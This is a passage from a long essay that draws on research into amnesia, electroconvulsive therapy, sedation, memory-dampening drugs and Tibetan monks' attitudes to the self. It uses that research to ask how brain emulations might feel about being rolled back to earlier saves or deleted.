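Resentment usually needs a memory of what somebody did. Molaison could have become angry at his surgeon after learning what had happened, but he would have had to learn it again each time he forgot. Psychotherapists have found that amnesic patients can still develop feelings about a person over time. *Like a rolling stone*, an article on psychotherapy with such patients, says that they can learn the emotional value of experiences and use it in their decisions. Sacks cites a study in which amnesic patients formed emotional bonds with an analyst they didn't remember meeting. They could presumably come to dislike someone in the same way.

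A fully reset emulation couldn't build up even this kind of wordless dislike. But unlike Wearing, she would have time to become angry. If the operator restored Monday's save every Friday at 17:00, each restored person could have most of a week to read the logs, count the earlier resets and decide what to do. Wearing crossed out his earlier diary entries as false, even though they were in his own handwriting. The emulation could check her records against other people's, so she would be much more likely to believe them.

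The operator would also have to deal with everyone he hadn't reset. Wearing couldn't remember from one minute to the next that he wanted to leave the psychiatric unit, so Deborah campaigned for him, and it took her huge efforts to get him out. An emulation's friends could also keep track of her complaints, and after fifty resets they might be much angrier than she was.

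## Memory loss that patients agreed to: electroconvulsive therapy and sedation

Nobody knew that surgery would stop Henry Molaison from forming memories, so his surgeon couldn't warn him, but an emulation who agreed to a rollback would know exactly what she would lose. Patients make a similar trade-off when they accept electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression, or a sedative for an unpleasant procedure. Many say afterwards that it was worth it. Others are still angry years later, often about how their doctors behaved as well as the missing memories.

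### How much electroconvulsive therapy erases

In electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), doctors give the patient a general anaesthetic, then pass an electric current through her brain to cause a seizure. A course usually takes six to twelve sessions over three or four weeks, according to *A Survey of 1144 ECT Recipients, Family Members and Friends* (Read, Johnstone and colleagues, 2025). Doctors either put electrodes on both sides of the head (bilateral ECT) or stimulate mainly the right side (right unilateral ECT).

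Patients often lose memories from before ECT. *Autobiographical memory after electroconvulsive therapy* (Mathiassen, Semkovska and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies comparing 432 ECT patients with 173 people who had not had it. The patients lost more memories of their own lives than the comparison groups did. The difference was small after unilateral ECT (0.32 standard deviations) and large after bilateral ECT (0.82). Earlier research suggests that memories from the six months before treatment are affected most. Four of the studies tested patients again after six months or a year, and the patients' scores had not recovered. Mathiassen and colleagues call this conclusion tentative, because most of the studies were small and few assigned patients to treatments at random.

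In *Retrograde amnesia following electroconvulsive therapy for depression*, Jelovac, Landau and colleagues (2025) studied 210 in-patients with depression at a Dublin hospital, some of whom had ECT while others had only drugs and ordinary care. Before treatment, interviewers asked the patients about their lives. They asked the same questions within days of treatment ending and again three months later. Each patient's score was the share of their original answers that they could repeat.

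Patients who never had ECT failed to repeat about a quarter of their answers. Patients who had unilateral ECT did worse by 7 to 10 percentage points, and those who had bilateral ECT, with an electrode on each temple, did worse by 18 to 21. Out of every hundred details, people would lose roughly 25 without ECT, 33 after unilateral ECT and 44 after bilateral ECT (author's arithmetic). A patient who finds gaps in her memory after ECT may well have lost some of those memories without it, and she can't tell which ones.

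*Retrograde autobiographical amnesia following electroconvulsive therapy in patients treated for depression* (Stachura, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 interview-based studies and concluded that not knowing the cause or extent of their memory loss may itself distress patients. A restored emulation who was told the truth about the rollback would be better off in this respect, because she would know that she had lost everything after Monday at 9:00 and nothing before it.

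### Why surveys and tests disagree

In 2003, the Royal College of Psychiatrists told British patients that more than 80% of people were satisfied with ECT and that the memory loss was not clinically important. *Patients' perspectives on electroconvulsive therapy* (Rose, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2003) called both claims unfounded. The review found 35 studies of patients' views, seven of which met its criteria for investigating memory loss. It concluded that at least a third of patients reported persistent memory loss.

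Four of the seven studies asked specifically about persistent or permanent loss, and between 29% and 55% of patients reported it. *A response to yet another defence of ECT*, written by critics of the treatment, traces the 55% to patients questioned three years after treatment and the 29% to patients questioned after four to nine years. In the largest study, of 418 people, 40% reported a permanent loss of past memories. The patients in the studies with the highest and lowest figures had been treated in the 1970s with a type of current that doctors have since abandoned. Defenders of ECT also object that three of the seven studies broke the review's own rule that at least six months should have passed since treatment.

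Rose and colleagues also found that patients' reports of benefit varied with the methods researchers used. Later surveys show how much the answers can depend on the question. In 2016 the Royal College asked patients "Did ECT help you?" and 77% said yes, but they had no way to say that ECT had made things worse. Read and colleagues included that option in their survey, and 45% of recipients said that the problem for which they had ECT improved, while 37% said it got worse.

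The two surveys also reached different people. Read and colleagues, whose team included three people who had received ECT, recruited 858 recipients in 44 countries through mental health organisations and social media. They told hospital staff not to invite patients, so that nobody would feel pressured. But people who were content with their treatment ten years ago have little reason to follow such organisations or answer as many as 84 questions. Surveys run by the people who give the treatment may instead understate dissatisfaction, since patients may not want to complain to them. Griffiths and O’Neill-Kerr (2019), in *Patients’, Carers’, and the Public’s Perspectives on Electroconvulsive Therapy*, concluded from the wider literature that most recipients view ECT positively and that many report no memory loss.

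Harrop, Cunliffe and colleagues (2026), in *An international survey of the relatives and friends of electroconvulsive therapy recipients*, report that between 51% and 73% of 286 relatives and friends saw memory loss, depending on the kind of memory. Their answers are not an independent check on the recipients' answers, because the researchers found both groups in the same way and gave them the same questionnaire.

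Objective tests have often given more reassuring results. Maria Semkovska and Declan McLoughlin combined tests of 2,981 patients in *Objective cognitive performance associated with electroconvulsive therapy for depression* (2010). According to Mathiassen and colleagues' summary, patients were slower and worse at planning and learning new material for the first three days after ECT, but recovered over the following two weeks. A patient could do well on all of these tests and still have forgotten events in her own life, such as her daughter's wedding.

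Even the interview that researchers now use to test old memories may miss part of the loss. Most of its six topics concern events more than a year old, outside the period that ECT affects most. It also covers last New Year's Eve, but a patient who spends every New Year's Eve with her sister could answer correctly without remembering the latest one. Mathiassen and colleagues therefore think the test gives a conservative estimate of the loss.

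### Patients who would do it again

Many patients accept even large memory losses. Harold Sackeim, a leading ECT researcher, wrote in *Memory and ECT* about patients who think the treatment saved their lives and return to productive work, yet "report that a large segment of their life is lost". He thought it would be "disingenuous and defensive" for doctors to blame the missing memories on the patients' illness.

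Sackeim's editorial introduced an account by one such patient, Anne Donahue, who had ECT in 1995 and 1996. She wrote that it may have saved her life and that she would choose it again, but that she had lost far more memory than her doctors had expected or warned her about. Her account shows that a patient can be grateful for the treatment and still critical of the warning.

A patient who agrees to more ECT after losing memories gives stronger evidence of acceptance than one who agrees the first time, because she knows what she may lose. A woman writing in Dartmouth Medicine had lost her memories of a year to ECT and never recovered any details. A decade later she was in hospital again, and talk therapy and medicines weren't working. She agreed to a second course because it seemed her only hope, though she was probably more afraid than she had been the first time. Her mood improved quickly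 and she went home. She calls ECT "a gift wrapped in thorns". *The One Good Thing About My Memory Loss From Electroconvulsive Therapy* (The Mighty, 2021) is by another patient, who has retrograde amnesia from many treatments but says she must have them because hardly anything else relieves her depression.

An emulation might likewise agree to a second rollback and still dread it. But these women chose between losing memories and staying severely ill, and few emulations would face such a choice. Neuroscience News reports that only 15% of women and 29% of men among the ECT recipients surveyed by Read and colleagues would want it again.

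Whether the treatment worked seems to affect how patients see the loss. Stachura and colleagues found this in many of the accounts they reviewed. A preliminary study, *Improvement in Depressive Symptoms Is Not Associated with the Severity of Autobiographical Amnesia*, found no sign that patients who recover lose fewer memories. If that holds up, they probably lose about as much as the others but mind it less because the treatment helped them.

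A restored emulation may find it harder to feel that she gained something in return for her lost memories. Suppose she starts having panic attacks on Wednesday, can't bear them by Friday, and asks the operator to return her to Monday's save. The restoration works perfectly, but the woman who wakes has never had a panic attack, so she feels no relief and notices only that her week is gone. Donahue could remember her depression well enough to think the memory loss was worth it, but the restored woman would have to trust the Friday person's judgment that it was.

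### What the angry patients are angry about

Some of the anger is about the loss itself. People interviewed for Hexi's *Electroconvulsive Treatment (ECT)* worried more about memory loss than any other side effect, and some had lost memories they treasured. Anne Watkinson, a former mental health nursing student, lost two very important years, and her family is helping her fill in the gaps. In *Recipients’ experience with information provision for electroconvulsive therapy (ECT)*, a woman with severe memory loss says "it's like I have not existed before". Another person in that study passed exams at school and didn't notice any difficulty until a few years after treatment. If an operator asked a restored emulation how she felt an hour after waking her, the answer might be very different from the one she would give a month later, once she had met everyone who remembered the week she had lost.

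Many patients also say that nobody warned them properly. Rose, Wykes and colleagues (2005), in *Information, consent and perceived coercion*, reviewed 17 papers and reports and 134 first-hand accounts. In most of the studies that measured this, about half of patients thought they had received an adequate explanation. More than half of the spontaneous complaints about poor information concerned long-term memory loss. Read, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *A large exploratory survey of electroconvulsive therapy recipients, family members and friends*, found that 63% of recipients recalled a warning about temporary memory problems but only 17% recalled one about long-term or permanent problems. A patient who expected temporary memory loss has a reasonable complaint if the loss is permanent.

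Being disbelieved can add to the grievance. Six of the people interviewed for *Recipients’ experience* were strongly critical of ECT, objecting to the lack of information or acknowledgement as well as to the damage to their memories. The seven people in Shipwright and Murphy (2024), *Long-Term Adverse Effects After Electroconvulsive Therapy (ECT)*, felt that health professionals had misunderstood them before treatment began. A patient can't easily prove that she once had a memory, and doctors may attribute her complaint to depression. After a rollback, the computer's records would show what the operator had erased, so he couldn't plausibly tell the restored person that she was imagining the gap. He could still tell her that the missing week had been unimportant, which she might find nearly as insulting.

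Patients also resent having had no real choice. In a 2005 review by Rose and colleagues, about a third of those who had signed a consent form said they had not freely agreed. One woman said her doctor had threatened to detain her under the Mental Health Act if she refused. Others saw no point in refusing because they thought they would be treated anyway. For *Adverse Psychological Effects of ECT* (1999), Johnstone interviewed twenty people who had found ECT upsetting, fourteen of whom had signed consent forms. They described shame, helplessness and a sense of assault, and few had told staff how strongly they felt. Because Johnstone chose people who were upset, her interviews can't show how common such feelings are, but they do show that staff may not hear about them. An emulation would have even more reason to keep quiet in front of an operator who could roll her back again.

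But people with little choice do not always resent it. One study in the 2005 review found that patients who were legally compelled to have ECT were satisfied with it in retrospect. Rose and colleagues also cite a survey of long-stay psychiatric patients in which 82% did not know they could refuse their medicines, yet the patients were happy with the situation. So coercion may matter most when it leads to a loss that the person minds.

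None of this research can show how much a good warning reduces resentment. In the surveys, patients who lost a lot of memory may remember the warnings as worse than they were, and patients who recovered may not care what the doctor left out. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some patients to get fuller warnings than others and then follow both groups for years.

### Forgetting the agreement

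Patients may simply have forgotten a warning, because ECT mainly affects memories from the months before treatment, when the doctor explains the risks and the patient signs the form. Rose and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that some people may have forgotten what they were told, but there were so many complaints that they doubted this explained them all.

The relatives surveyed by Read and colleagues provide a rough check on what recipients recalled. Of the 73 relatives who had been involved when staff explained the treatment and who answered the question, 36 (49%) recalled hearing that memory problems could be long-term or permanent, compared with 17% of recipients. Recipients may have forgotten the warning, or staff may explain more when a relative is in the room. The relatives were describing only some patients, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

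A rollback could erase all memory of having consented to it. Suppose an emulation agrees on Wednesday, fully informed, to be restored on Friday from a save made on Monday. The operator can show the restored person a recording of her agreeing, but she may wonder what he said to her before it started, much as a patient may look at her signature and remember only that she was heavily medicated at the time.

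If the operator asks her at 8:55 on Monday instead, the restored person will remember saying yes. But she doesn't yet know what the week will contain, so she can't judge how much she would be giving up. By Friday she knows what she would lose, but the rollback will erase her memory of whatever she says about it. The operator could ask her at both times and go ahead only if she still agreed on Friday. If she also left a message in her own words, the restored person would have good reason to believe that the choice had been hers.

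A patient who agrees to ECT may also be too ill to choose well. Watkinson normally read up on any treatment doctors offered her, but she read very little about ECT, possibly because she was so unwell. Some of the people Johnstone interviewed had been desperate enough to try anything. Similarly, an emulation having a panic attack might ask for a rollback that her Monday self, who has to live with the result, would have refused.

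### Awake under sedation

A sedated patient agrees before the gap in her memory begins. Doctors often give midazolam, a benzodiazepine, before short, unpleasant procedures. At a moderate dose, the patient can still talk and follow instructions, but she doesn't form lasting memories of what happens. She usually keeps the memories she already had, including her conversation with the doctor. This matches the situation of an emulation who agrees just before a save, goes through something unpleasant, and is then rolled back.

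Sedated patients often seem untroubled, but this is weak evidence of how an emulation would feel during the hours she was going to lose. Midazolam relieves anxiety as well as blocking memory, while a planned rollback would do nothing to calm her.

General anaesthesia provides better evidence, because some patients who should be unconscious turn out to be awake. They often can't show it, because the anaesthetist has also given them a drug that paralyses the muscles. *General Anesthesia*, a review of what anaesthesia reveals about consciousness, describes a test called the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm, which keeps the drug out of the forearm. The anaesthetist then asks the patient to squeeze with that hand, which she can do if she is awake.

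Robert Sanders and colleagues tried this in 2017 with 260 adults, just after anaesthetists had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve of them (4.6%) squeezed when asked, and five of the twelve squeezed again to report that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. In 2023 Richard Lennertz and colleagues repeated the test with 338 people aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11%) responded.

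The five people in pain presumably minded it at the time, but afterwards they did not remember it. If the researchers had asked only after surgery, they would have counted no cases. Similarly, anyone studying whether emulations suffer before a rollback would have to ask them before it happened and keep the answers where the rollback couldn't erase them.

Patients who consent to an anaesthetic generally expect to be unconscious, so their consent doesn't show that they would accept being in pain and forgetting it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked readers to imagine facing an operation like the one in Parfit's hospital, where they would scream and beg the surgeon to stop but later forget it. His informal impression was that most people are remarkably indifferent to the pain they would suffer. When he imagined himself on the operating table, he felt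 pity, but no more than he would feel for a stranger.

This seems to conflict with Bernard Williams's view that forgetting gives no comfort about future pain, but the order of events may explain part of the difference. Williams's captive loses his memories before the pain, while Kahneman's patient loses hers afterwards and ends up safe in a hospital bed. People can easily imagine waking up in that bed, and they generally prefer their pain to be in the past. An emulation asked on Monday morning might picture herself after the rollback and agree cheerfully. By Friday, when she is in pain, she may beg the operator to stop, and he will have to decide whether her agreement on Monday still counts.

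If she does agree, her situation is still only partly comparable to that of these patients. Like Hanson's party guest, a sedated patient keeps the same body and brain. Even a patient who loses two years of memories to ECT carries on from the day of her last treatment, and may keep habits, skills and feelings from the time she can't remember. Neither patient has to believe that she will lose anything except some memories. The Friday person may believe that her own life ends at 17:00, and we can't infer from a patient's consent to treatment that she would also consent if she believed that.

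## Surveys on memory erasure and memory-dampening drugs

Memory-dampening drugs would deliberately weaken a memory or the emotion attached to it, whereas forgetting is an unwanted side effect of electroconvulsive therapy. Surveys about these drugs therefore come closer to measuring whether people would give up part of their past to feel better. Most respondents say they wouldn't, even when they imagine being the victim of a violent assault.

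### What the drugs can do

The best-known of these drugs is propranolol, which doctors commonly prescribe for high blood pressure. One hope was that a dose soon after a trauma would stop the brain from storing the memory with so much emotion. Henry, Fishman and Youngner (2007) were optimistic about this use in *Propranolol and the Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*. Researchers have also tried the drug on older memories, in reconsolidation therapy. The theory, according to *Tackling the global problem of traumatic stress in low-income countries*, is that recalling a memory under certain conditions makes it unstable for a while, and the brain has to make new proteins to store it again. Propranolol appears to interfere with this restorage. Patients therefore recall the trauma while the drug is in their bodies, and the brain should then store the memory with less emotion.

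Trials have had mixed results. Astill Wright, Horstmann and colleagues (2021), in *Consolidation/reconsolidation therapies for the prevention and treatment of PTSD and re-experiencing*, reviewed 25 randomized trials of drugs and other methods. They found a large benefit from reconsolidation treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but most of the trials had a significant risk of bias. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment* describes a trial in Nepal with about 46 participants (author's arithmetic) who had all had symptoms for more than six months. Some took propranolol once a week for six weeks, and the others took an antidepressant every day for six months. Both groups improved, and at the last check nobody scored above the cut-off for PTSD. But the trial had no placebo group, so it can't show how much either drug helped. *Perioperative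 Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* describes a placebo-controlled trial in which propranolol made no reliable difference to patients' fear of the dentist.

Even if a memory-dampening drug works, the patient still knows what happened to her. Researchers in Amsterdam found that people startled less at frightening images after taking a beta-blocker. The headline of Science Media Centre's *scientists react to research on the ethics of eradicating bad memories* went much further than what those tests showed. No drug can yet remove a chosen event from a person's memory, and scientists have come closer to doing so only in animals. Neuronline, a website of the Society for Neuroscience, describes infusing a drug that blocks protein production into an animal's brain while the animal recalls something frightening. Burkett (2025), in *Memory Erasure and Forgetting Who You Are*, discusses a technique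 for deleting selected traumatic memories, which researchers at Tohoku University in Japan have tested only on mice.

### Wanting the choice without wanting the drug

In *Attitudes about memory dampening drugs depend on context and country*, Newman, Berkowitz and colleagues (2011) asked Americans and New Zealanders to imagine being assaulted, either as a soldier on a peacekeeping mission or as a restaurant manager walking home from work. Participants then said whether they should receive a memory-dampening drug and whether they would want to take it.

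Nash, Berkowitz and Roche (2016), in *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, report that 54% of participants in that study would want the choice of having the drug, but only 18% would take it. So at least two-thirds of the people who wanted the choice would have turned the drug down (this report's calculation).

Americans who imagined being the soldier were more in favour of access to the drug than those who imagined being the manager. They may have thought that a country owes more to people it sends into danger, or that a soldier's memories would be worse than a manager's. Newman and colleagues report this difference only for the Americans.

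An emulation might likewise want the right to return herself to an earlier save, yet almost never use it. An operator couldn't conclude from how rarely she asked for a rollback that she didn't care who controlled the saves.

The participants may have had ordinary reasons for refusing, such as a dislike of taking drugs. Newman and Loftus (2012), in *Updating Ebbinghaus on the Science of Memory*, add that the imagined drug was meant to reduce the risk of developing PTSD. The participants were therefore turning down protection against an illness they might never get, and someone who has had nightmares for six months might well answer differently.

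Nobody appears to have asked trauma survivors and the general public the same questions. In the trial in Nepal, 87% of participants completed the first six weeks of treatment, which gives a rough idea of what some survivors will accept. However, some participants were taking the antidepressant, and survivors who wanted to leave their memories alone would not have signed up. Some victims prefer to keep painful memories, even when keeping them is harmful.

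People don't seem very eager to lose milder memories either. In *The Worth*, a poll by the consultancy Dectech, 26% would pay more than £20 to delete an embarrassing memory, while 54% would pay that much to make new memories over dinner with a guest of their choice. What people would pay also depends on how much money they have and how embarrassing the memory is, so this is weak evidence that they want to keep their pasts intact. But participants could pick any embarrassing memory to delete, whereas an emulation who rolled back to Monday to forget an embarrassing remark would also lose the rest of her week.

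### Separating work from home

YouGov (2025) asked 2,151 American adults about a much more drastic procedure, which would completely separate a person's work memories from her personal ones. The television drama *Severance* is based on this idea, and its office workers can't remember their jobs at home or their personal lives at work. In the survey, 14% said they would be likely to have the procedure and 74% said they would be unlikely to, including 64% who answered "not at all likely".

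In the same poll, YouGov asked whether other people should be free to have it, and 22% were in favour and 61% against. In the other survey, 54% wanted the choice of a memory-dampening drug. The two surveys used different people and questions, so we can't compare the figures exactly. But people may find it easier to accept a change to memory that treats an injury than one that makes someone more convenient to employ.

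This matters for Hanson's forecast, in which emulations hand their dull work to task copies and choose not to remember it. Most of YouGov's respondents didn't want to forget their working days, even though forgetting would have spared them the boring parts. But an employer who could copy anyone would still find plenty of volunteers. If 4% of people are very likely to accept, that is far more than Hanson's and Shulman's arguments require.

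YouGov put the question to the person who would go home in the evening and collect the pay. The person at the office would experience only work and might bitterly regret the decision. The office worker in *Severance* doesn't remember ever having had an evening, whereas the accountant's task copy remembers her whole life up to 9:00 on Monday and knows what sort of evening she is missing. Neither can go home at 17:00, but the copy ends, while the office worker will be back at her desk the next day.

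### Memory and identity

In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, gave the best-known arguments against memory-dampening drugs. The law professor Adam Kolber lists them in *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006). Some council members feared that the drugs would discourage people from coping honestly with trauma, interfere with personal identity and make life less genuine. They also worried that people would forget things they had a duty to remember and become less sensitive to the pain of others.

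The figures from Newman and colleagues are consistent with the worry about identity, but people can refuse a drug for reasons unrelated to identity. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis and Simmons, 2008) provides better evidence. In its four studies, healthy young people answered questions about drugs that would improve their social, emotional or mental abilities. They were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than traits such as concentration. They seem to have wanted to protect part of who they were, even from an improvement.

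These studies dealt with traits, though, and a short rollback hardly changes those. The person restored to Monday would be about as shy, patient or funny as she was on Friday. If people mainly want to protect their characters, she might object less to losing four days than to taking a drug that made her more outgoing. A long rollback could change her traits more. If she spent two years overcoming a fear of public speaking and was then restored to a save from before she began, she would lose an improvement she had worked for, and might feel that the operator had taken away part of who she was.

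### Whether memories have to be true

Some of the Council's members wanted people to live with their real pasts, however painful. Newman and Loftus point out that memory is not very accurate to begin with. People tend to remember their school grades as better than they were, and in one experiment 20% of participants vividly remembered an event they knew had never happened. A drug that took some of the emotion out of the memory of an assault might distort the past less than ordinary memory does. Still, someone can accept that her memories change on their own and object when another person changes them deliberately.

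In Nash and colleagues' first experiment, 758 adults in the United States and Britain imagined being morbidly obese and asking a therapist for help. In the scenario, they ate better and lost weight after several sessions of talking about childhood and food. Months later, the therapist confessed to planting false memories, either of loving vegetables as a child or of being very sick after eating ice cream and donuts. The participants then rated the therapy from 1 to 7.

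Respondents rated the therapy's acceptability for themselves at 3.93 on average, close to the middle of the scale, and slightly lower for other people, at 3.78. They disagreed sharply, with complete rejection the most common answer but a sizeable minority approving completely. People who disliked the therapy tended to hold stronger views than those who liked it.

Participants imagined learning that someone they trusted had secretly changed their memories, a discovery much like the one a restored emulation would make. Many found the therapy completely unacceptable even though it had worked. An emulation secretly rolled back for her own good might therefore be grateful or furious, and the operator would have trouble predicting which. But Nash and colleagues asked whether the therapy was acceptable, not how angry people would be. The therapist in their scenario also lied to the patient and left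 her with memories of things that never happened, whereas a rollback adds no false memories.

### Growth and authenticity

Later writers have worried less about whether every memory is accurate than about what people do with bad experiences. *Disembodied neurorights?*, published in January 2026, quotes an argument by Zawadzki and Adamczyk that removing or softening a painful memory could deprive someone of a "redemption sequence", a life story in which something terrible eventually leads to something good. For example, the survivor of an accident might go on to campaign for safer roads. They also suggest that changing her memory in this way might make her feel less able to control her life. González-Márquez (2023) argues that changing how people feel about past events could alter their moral reactions and even their core values.

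These worries give people a good reason to refuse a drug after an assault, since they may hope to put the experience to use, though it isn't clear how many of the people surveyed had such hopes. The argument also applies to some rollbacks more than others. A woman restored an hour after an accident loses her memory of it before she has done anything with the experience. If she were restored two years later, she would also lose her memory of the campaign, and colleagues would thank her for work she didn't remember doing.

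*Memory Modification and Authenticity* (2022) argues that no single verdict could cover all these cases, because the effect depends on what somebody changes and how. According to the paper, erasing or editing the facts in a memory is especially worrying if they help to explain who a person is. It also distinguishes gradual changes from sudden ones, and a victim's memory from a perpetrator's. By these standards, a rollback looks worse than propranolol, because it removes facts as well as feelings, all at once.

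A drug that erased only the memory of an assault might leave the PTSD behind, because people can develop PTSD after an assault they can't remember, for instance when the attacker drugged them. A full rollback would remove the fear as well as the memory, though the restored person might still wonder why her friends were treating her more gently than before.

The article also suggests that if memory modification became easy and common, the ideal of authenticity might change. Respondents to these surveys had probably never met anyone who had erased a memory. An emulation who had grown up among people who erased memories every week might find it no stranger than taking a painkiller, though the first people uploaded would not have grown up that way.

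### Freedom of memory and the missing witness

Kolber replied that many of the Council's worries gave too much weight to people's natural abilities. He argued that we have a deeply personal interest in controlling our own minds, which entitles us to some freedom of memory. The bioethicist John Harris similarly told the Science Media Centre that it is up to each person whether to risk the effects of erasing unpleasant memories, including "psychological discontinuity".

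The 54% who wanted the choice of a drug suggest moderate support for Kolber's position, and the poll about separating work from home suggests much less, though a right doesn't depend on popular support. Freedom of memory also protects people who want to remember. If the Friday person believes she is entitled to control what she remembers, she has grounds to object when an operator erases her week without asking.

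Kolber accepted that this freedom might have limits. Traumatic events often lead to court cases, and a victim who has dampened her memory may be a less useful witness. Critics also feared that criminals would give such drugs to witnesses. Kolber answered that most countries already had laws against this. A Medical Xpress report (2011) countered that criminals would hardly worry about the law, but added that giving a witness a pill might at least be better than killing them.

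A rollback would make this problem much worse. An operator who mistreated an emulation on Wednesday could restore Monday's save on Friday, and the only other person who remembered what he had done would be gone. An emulation could also use a rollback to hide her own guilt. *Can criminals use propranolol to erase crime-related memories?* (2018) responds to a suggestion that criminals might take the drug to fool "brain fingerprinting", which tests whether a suspect knows details of a crime. Propranolol seems poorly suited to this because it mainly affects emotion. But an emulation who committed a crime on Wednesday and returned to Monday's save could truthfully say she knew nothing about it.

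Software also offers a solution that drugs can't. Before the rollback, the operator could save the Friday person's latest state and give the file to a court. A judge could then wake her to testify. This might comfort her if she feared ending at 17:00, provided she trusted somebody to start her again. It would also settle some of the dispute about a duty to remember, because one branch could keep the memory while another lived without it. But it would be hard on the branch who kept the memory, especially if the court woke her only to talk about the worst day of her life.

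### When to decide

Unlike a drug that acts on one memory, a rollback removes everything since the save. How much worse this is depends on how recent the save is and how quickly the person decides. Suppose somebody attacks an emulation at 18:00, and she can choose to go back. If the system saved her at 17:55 and she decides at 18:30, she loses 35 minutes. She also cannot develop PTSD from the attack, and no existing drug can guarantee that. Some of the people who turned down a drug in the survey might accept a rollback like this.

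If her last save was on Monday at 9:00, she would lose two days, nine hours and thirty minutes. If she waited six months to see whether she recovered on her own, she would have to give up half a year to remove a single evening. Few people would make that trade unless they were suffering terribly. Reconsolidation therapy doesn't have this drawback. The patients in Nepal had been ill for more than six months and could still have treatment without giving up those months.

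So we can't infer from the 18% who would accept a drug that even fewer would accept a rollback. More people might accept a rollback to a recent save, and almost none might accept one to an old save. Some emulations would also refuse because they saw the rollback as death. The surveys suggest that many people value a painful past for reasons besides comfort, and an emulation with those values would want time to think. But a rollback erases the least in the first hour after the painful event, when she is probably still in shock and least able to judge what she will later want to have kept.

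## Tibetan monks and whether denying the self reduces fear of death

An emulation who saw a rollback as death might refuse one even in the first hour after an assault. Parfit's experience suggests that a change of belief could make her less afraid. He wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that when he believed in a further fact about who he was, his life had seemed like a glass tunnel through which he moved faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he became a reductionist, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared". Other people seemed closer, and he cared less about the rest of his own life. There would still be experiences after his death, but no chain of memories or intentions would connect them to his present ones. Once he saw that his death meant only this, it seemed less bad to him.

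Parfit was an unusual man, and he described only his own experience. Buddhists have taught a similar view of the self for more than two thousand years, so psychologists can survey whole communities to learn whether it reduces fear of death. If it does, an emulation who held this view should mind deletion less, and an operator might be able to teach it to her.

### The Buddhist argument

*Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, Nichols and colleagues, 2015) describes an argument that Tibetan Buddhists have inherited. On this view, suffering comes from attachment, aversion and confusion about reality, and part of that confusion is believing that the self is real and lasting. Someone who stops believing this should also stop fearing death, because there was never a self for death to destroy. The Indian philosopher Śāntideva also expected that people who no longer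 feared for themselves would be less selfish and care more for others.

In *Buddhist meditation and changes in the Sense of Self*, Lindahl and Britton (2019) point out that what Buddhists mean by denying the self varies between texts and traditions. They also cite research that divides the sense of self into several processes, from the story a person tells about her life to the basic feeling of being a body. Someone might therefore stop believing the story but still have the feeling.

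### What the monks said about the self

Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested the argument in *Death and the Self* (2018) by comparing Tibetans from monasteries at two places in India with lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus around Varanasi, and Americans who were mostly Christian or not religious. The Americans answered online, while the others filled in paper questionnaires in their own languages. Bilingual assistants translated the questions, other bilingual speakers checked the translations, and the team interviewed people who spoke only the local language to make sure they understood the questions. Thirty senior Tibetan monastic scholars also answered some of the questions the way a good Buddhist should.

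The team asked 520 people how connected they expected to be to themselves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same personality, values, tastes and goals). The same people rated how far they agreed that they had a core self that never changes. A slightly different group of 519 read ten reasons not to fear death and ticked the ones that reassured them. One was that no self stays the same over time. The table shows the answers alongside the results on fear and generosity.

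| Group | Connected to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Reassured that no self lasts | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
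| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | not given | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | not asked |

The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than any other group, and their answers about a core self did not differ reliably from the scholars' ideal. All of them gave a zero for five years. Their average over all three periods was 6.1, so their average for a single week was at most about 18 (author's arithmetic).

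When they gave that figure, the monastics were probably stating a doctrine they had learned and accepted rather than predicting what they would be like in a week, since nobody's values and tastes change almost entirely in that time. An emulation could likewise say sincerely that the Friday person is not the Monday person without having noticed any great change in herself.

Ticking a reassurance on the list is weaker evidence of believing it. Two-thirds of the Hindus said it comforted them that no self stays the same, although they believed in a core self about as strongly as the Americans did. Some may have ticked whatever sounded consoling.

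### What the monks feared

Nearly 1,600 people, including 300 monastics, then rated 31 statements about what would frighten them if they were going to die in one year. Four of the statements were about the destruction of the self or the personality. Nichols and colleagues had expected the monastics to be the least afraid of this, but they were by far the most afraid. Their average was 5.74 out of 7, while the other groups ranged from 3.04 to 3.63 and did not differ reliably from one another. Nina Strohminger wrote on Twitter that the findings were probably the strangest of her career, as Jarrett (2018) reports in *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?*

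The only fear of death that was stronger in the monastics was the one their training was supposed to remove. Their fear of other aspects of death, such as leaving goals unfulfilled, the effect on family or punishment in the hereafter, was similar to that of most other groups.

Because the statements give a date, they fit an emulation's situation better than a general question about mortality would. A person who will be deleted next year could answer them as written. They fit a short rollback less well, since the person restored to Monday still has the Friday person's personality. A task copy is somewhere between the two, because her personality continues in the accountant but her own program stops. We don't know which of these facts a monk would care about.

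In their earlier account, Garfield and colleagues described Tibetans as much more afraid of annihilation than Hindus or Americans. But in the 2018 paper, lay Tibetans had the lowest average fear among the groups surveyed, so the fear seems to be associated with monastic life rather than with being Tibetan. Monastics differ from their lay neighbours in many ways besides doctrine, though, and people already troubled by death may be more likely to enter a monastery.

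### Six months of life or five years for a stranger

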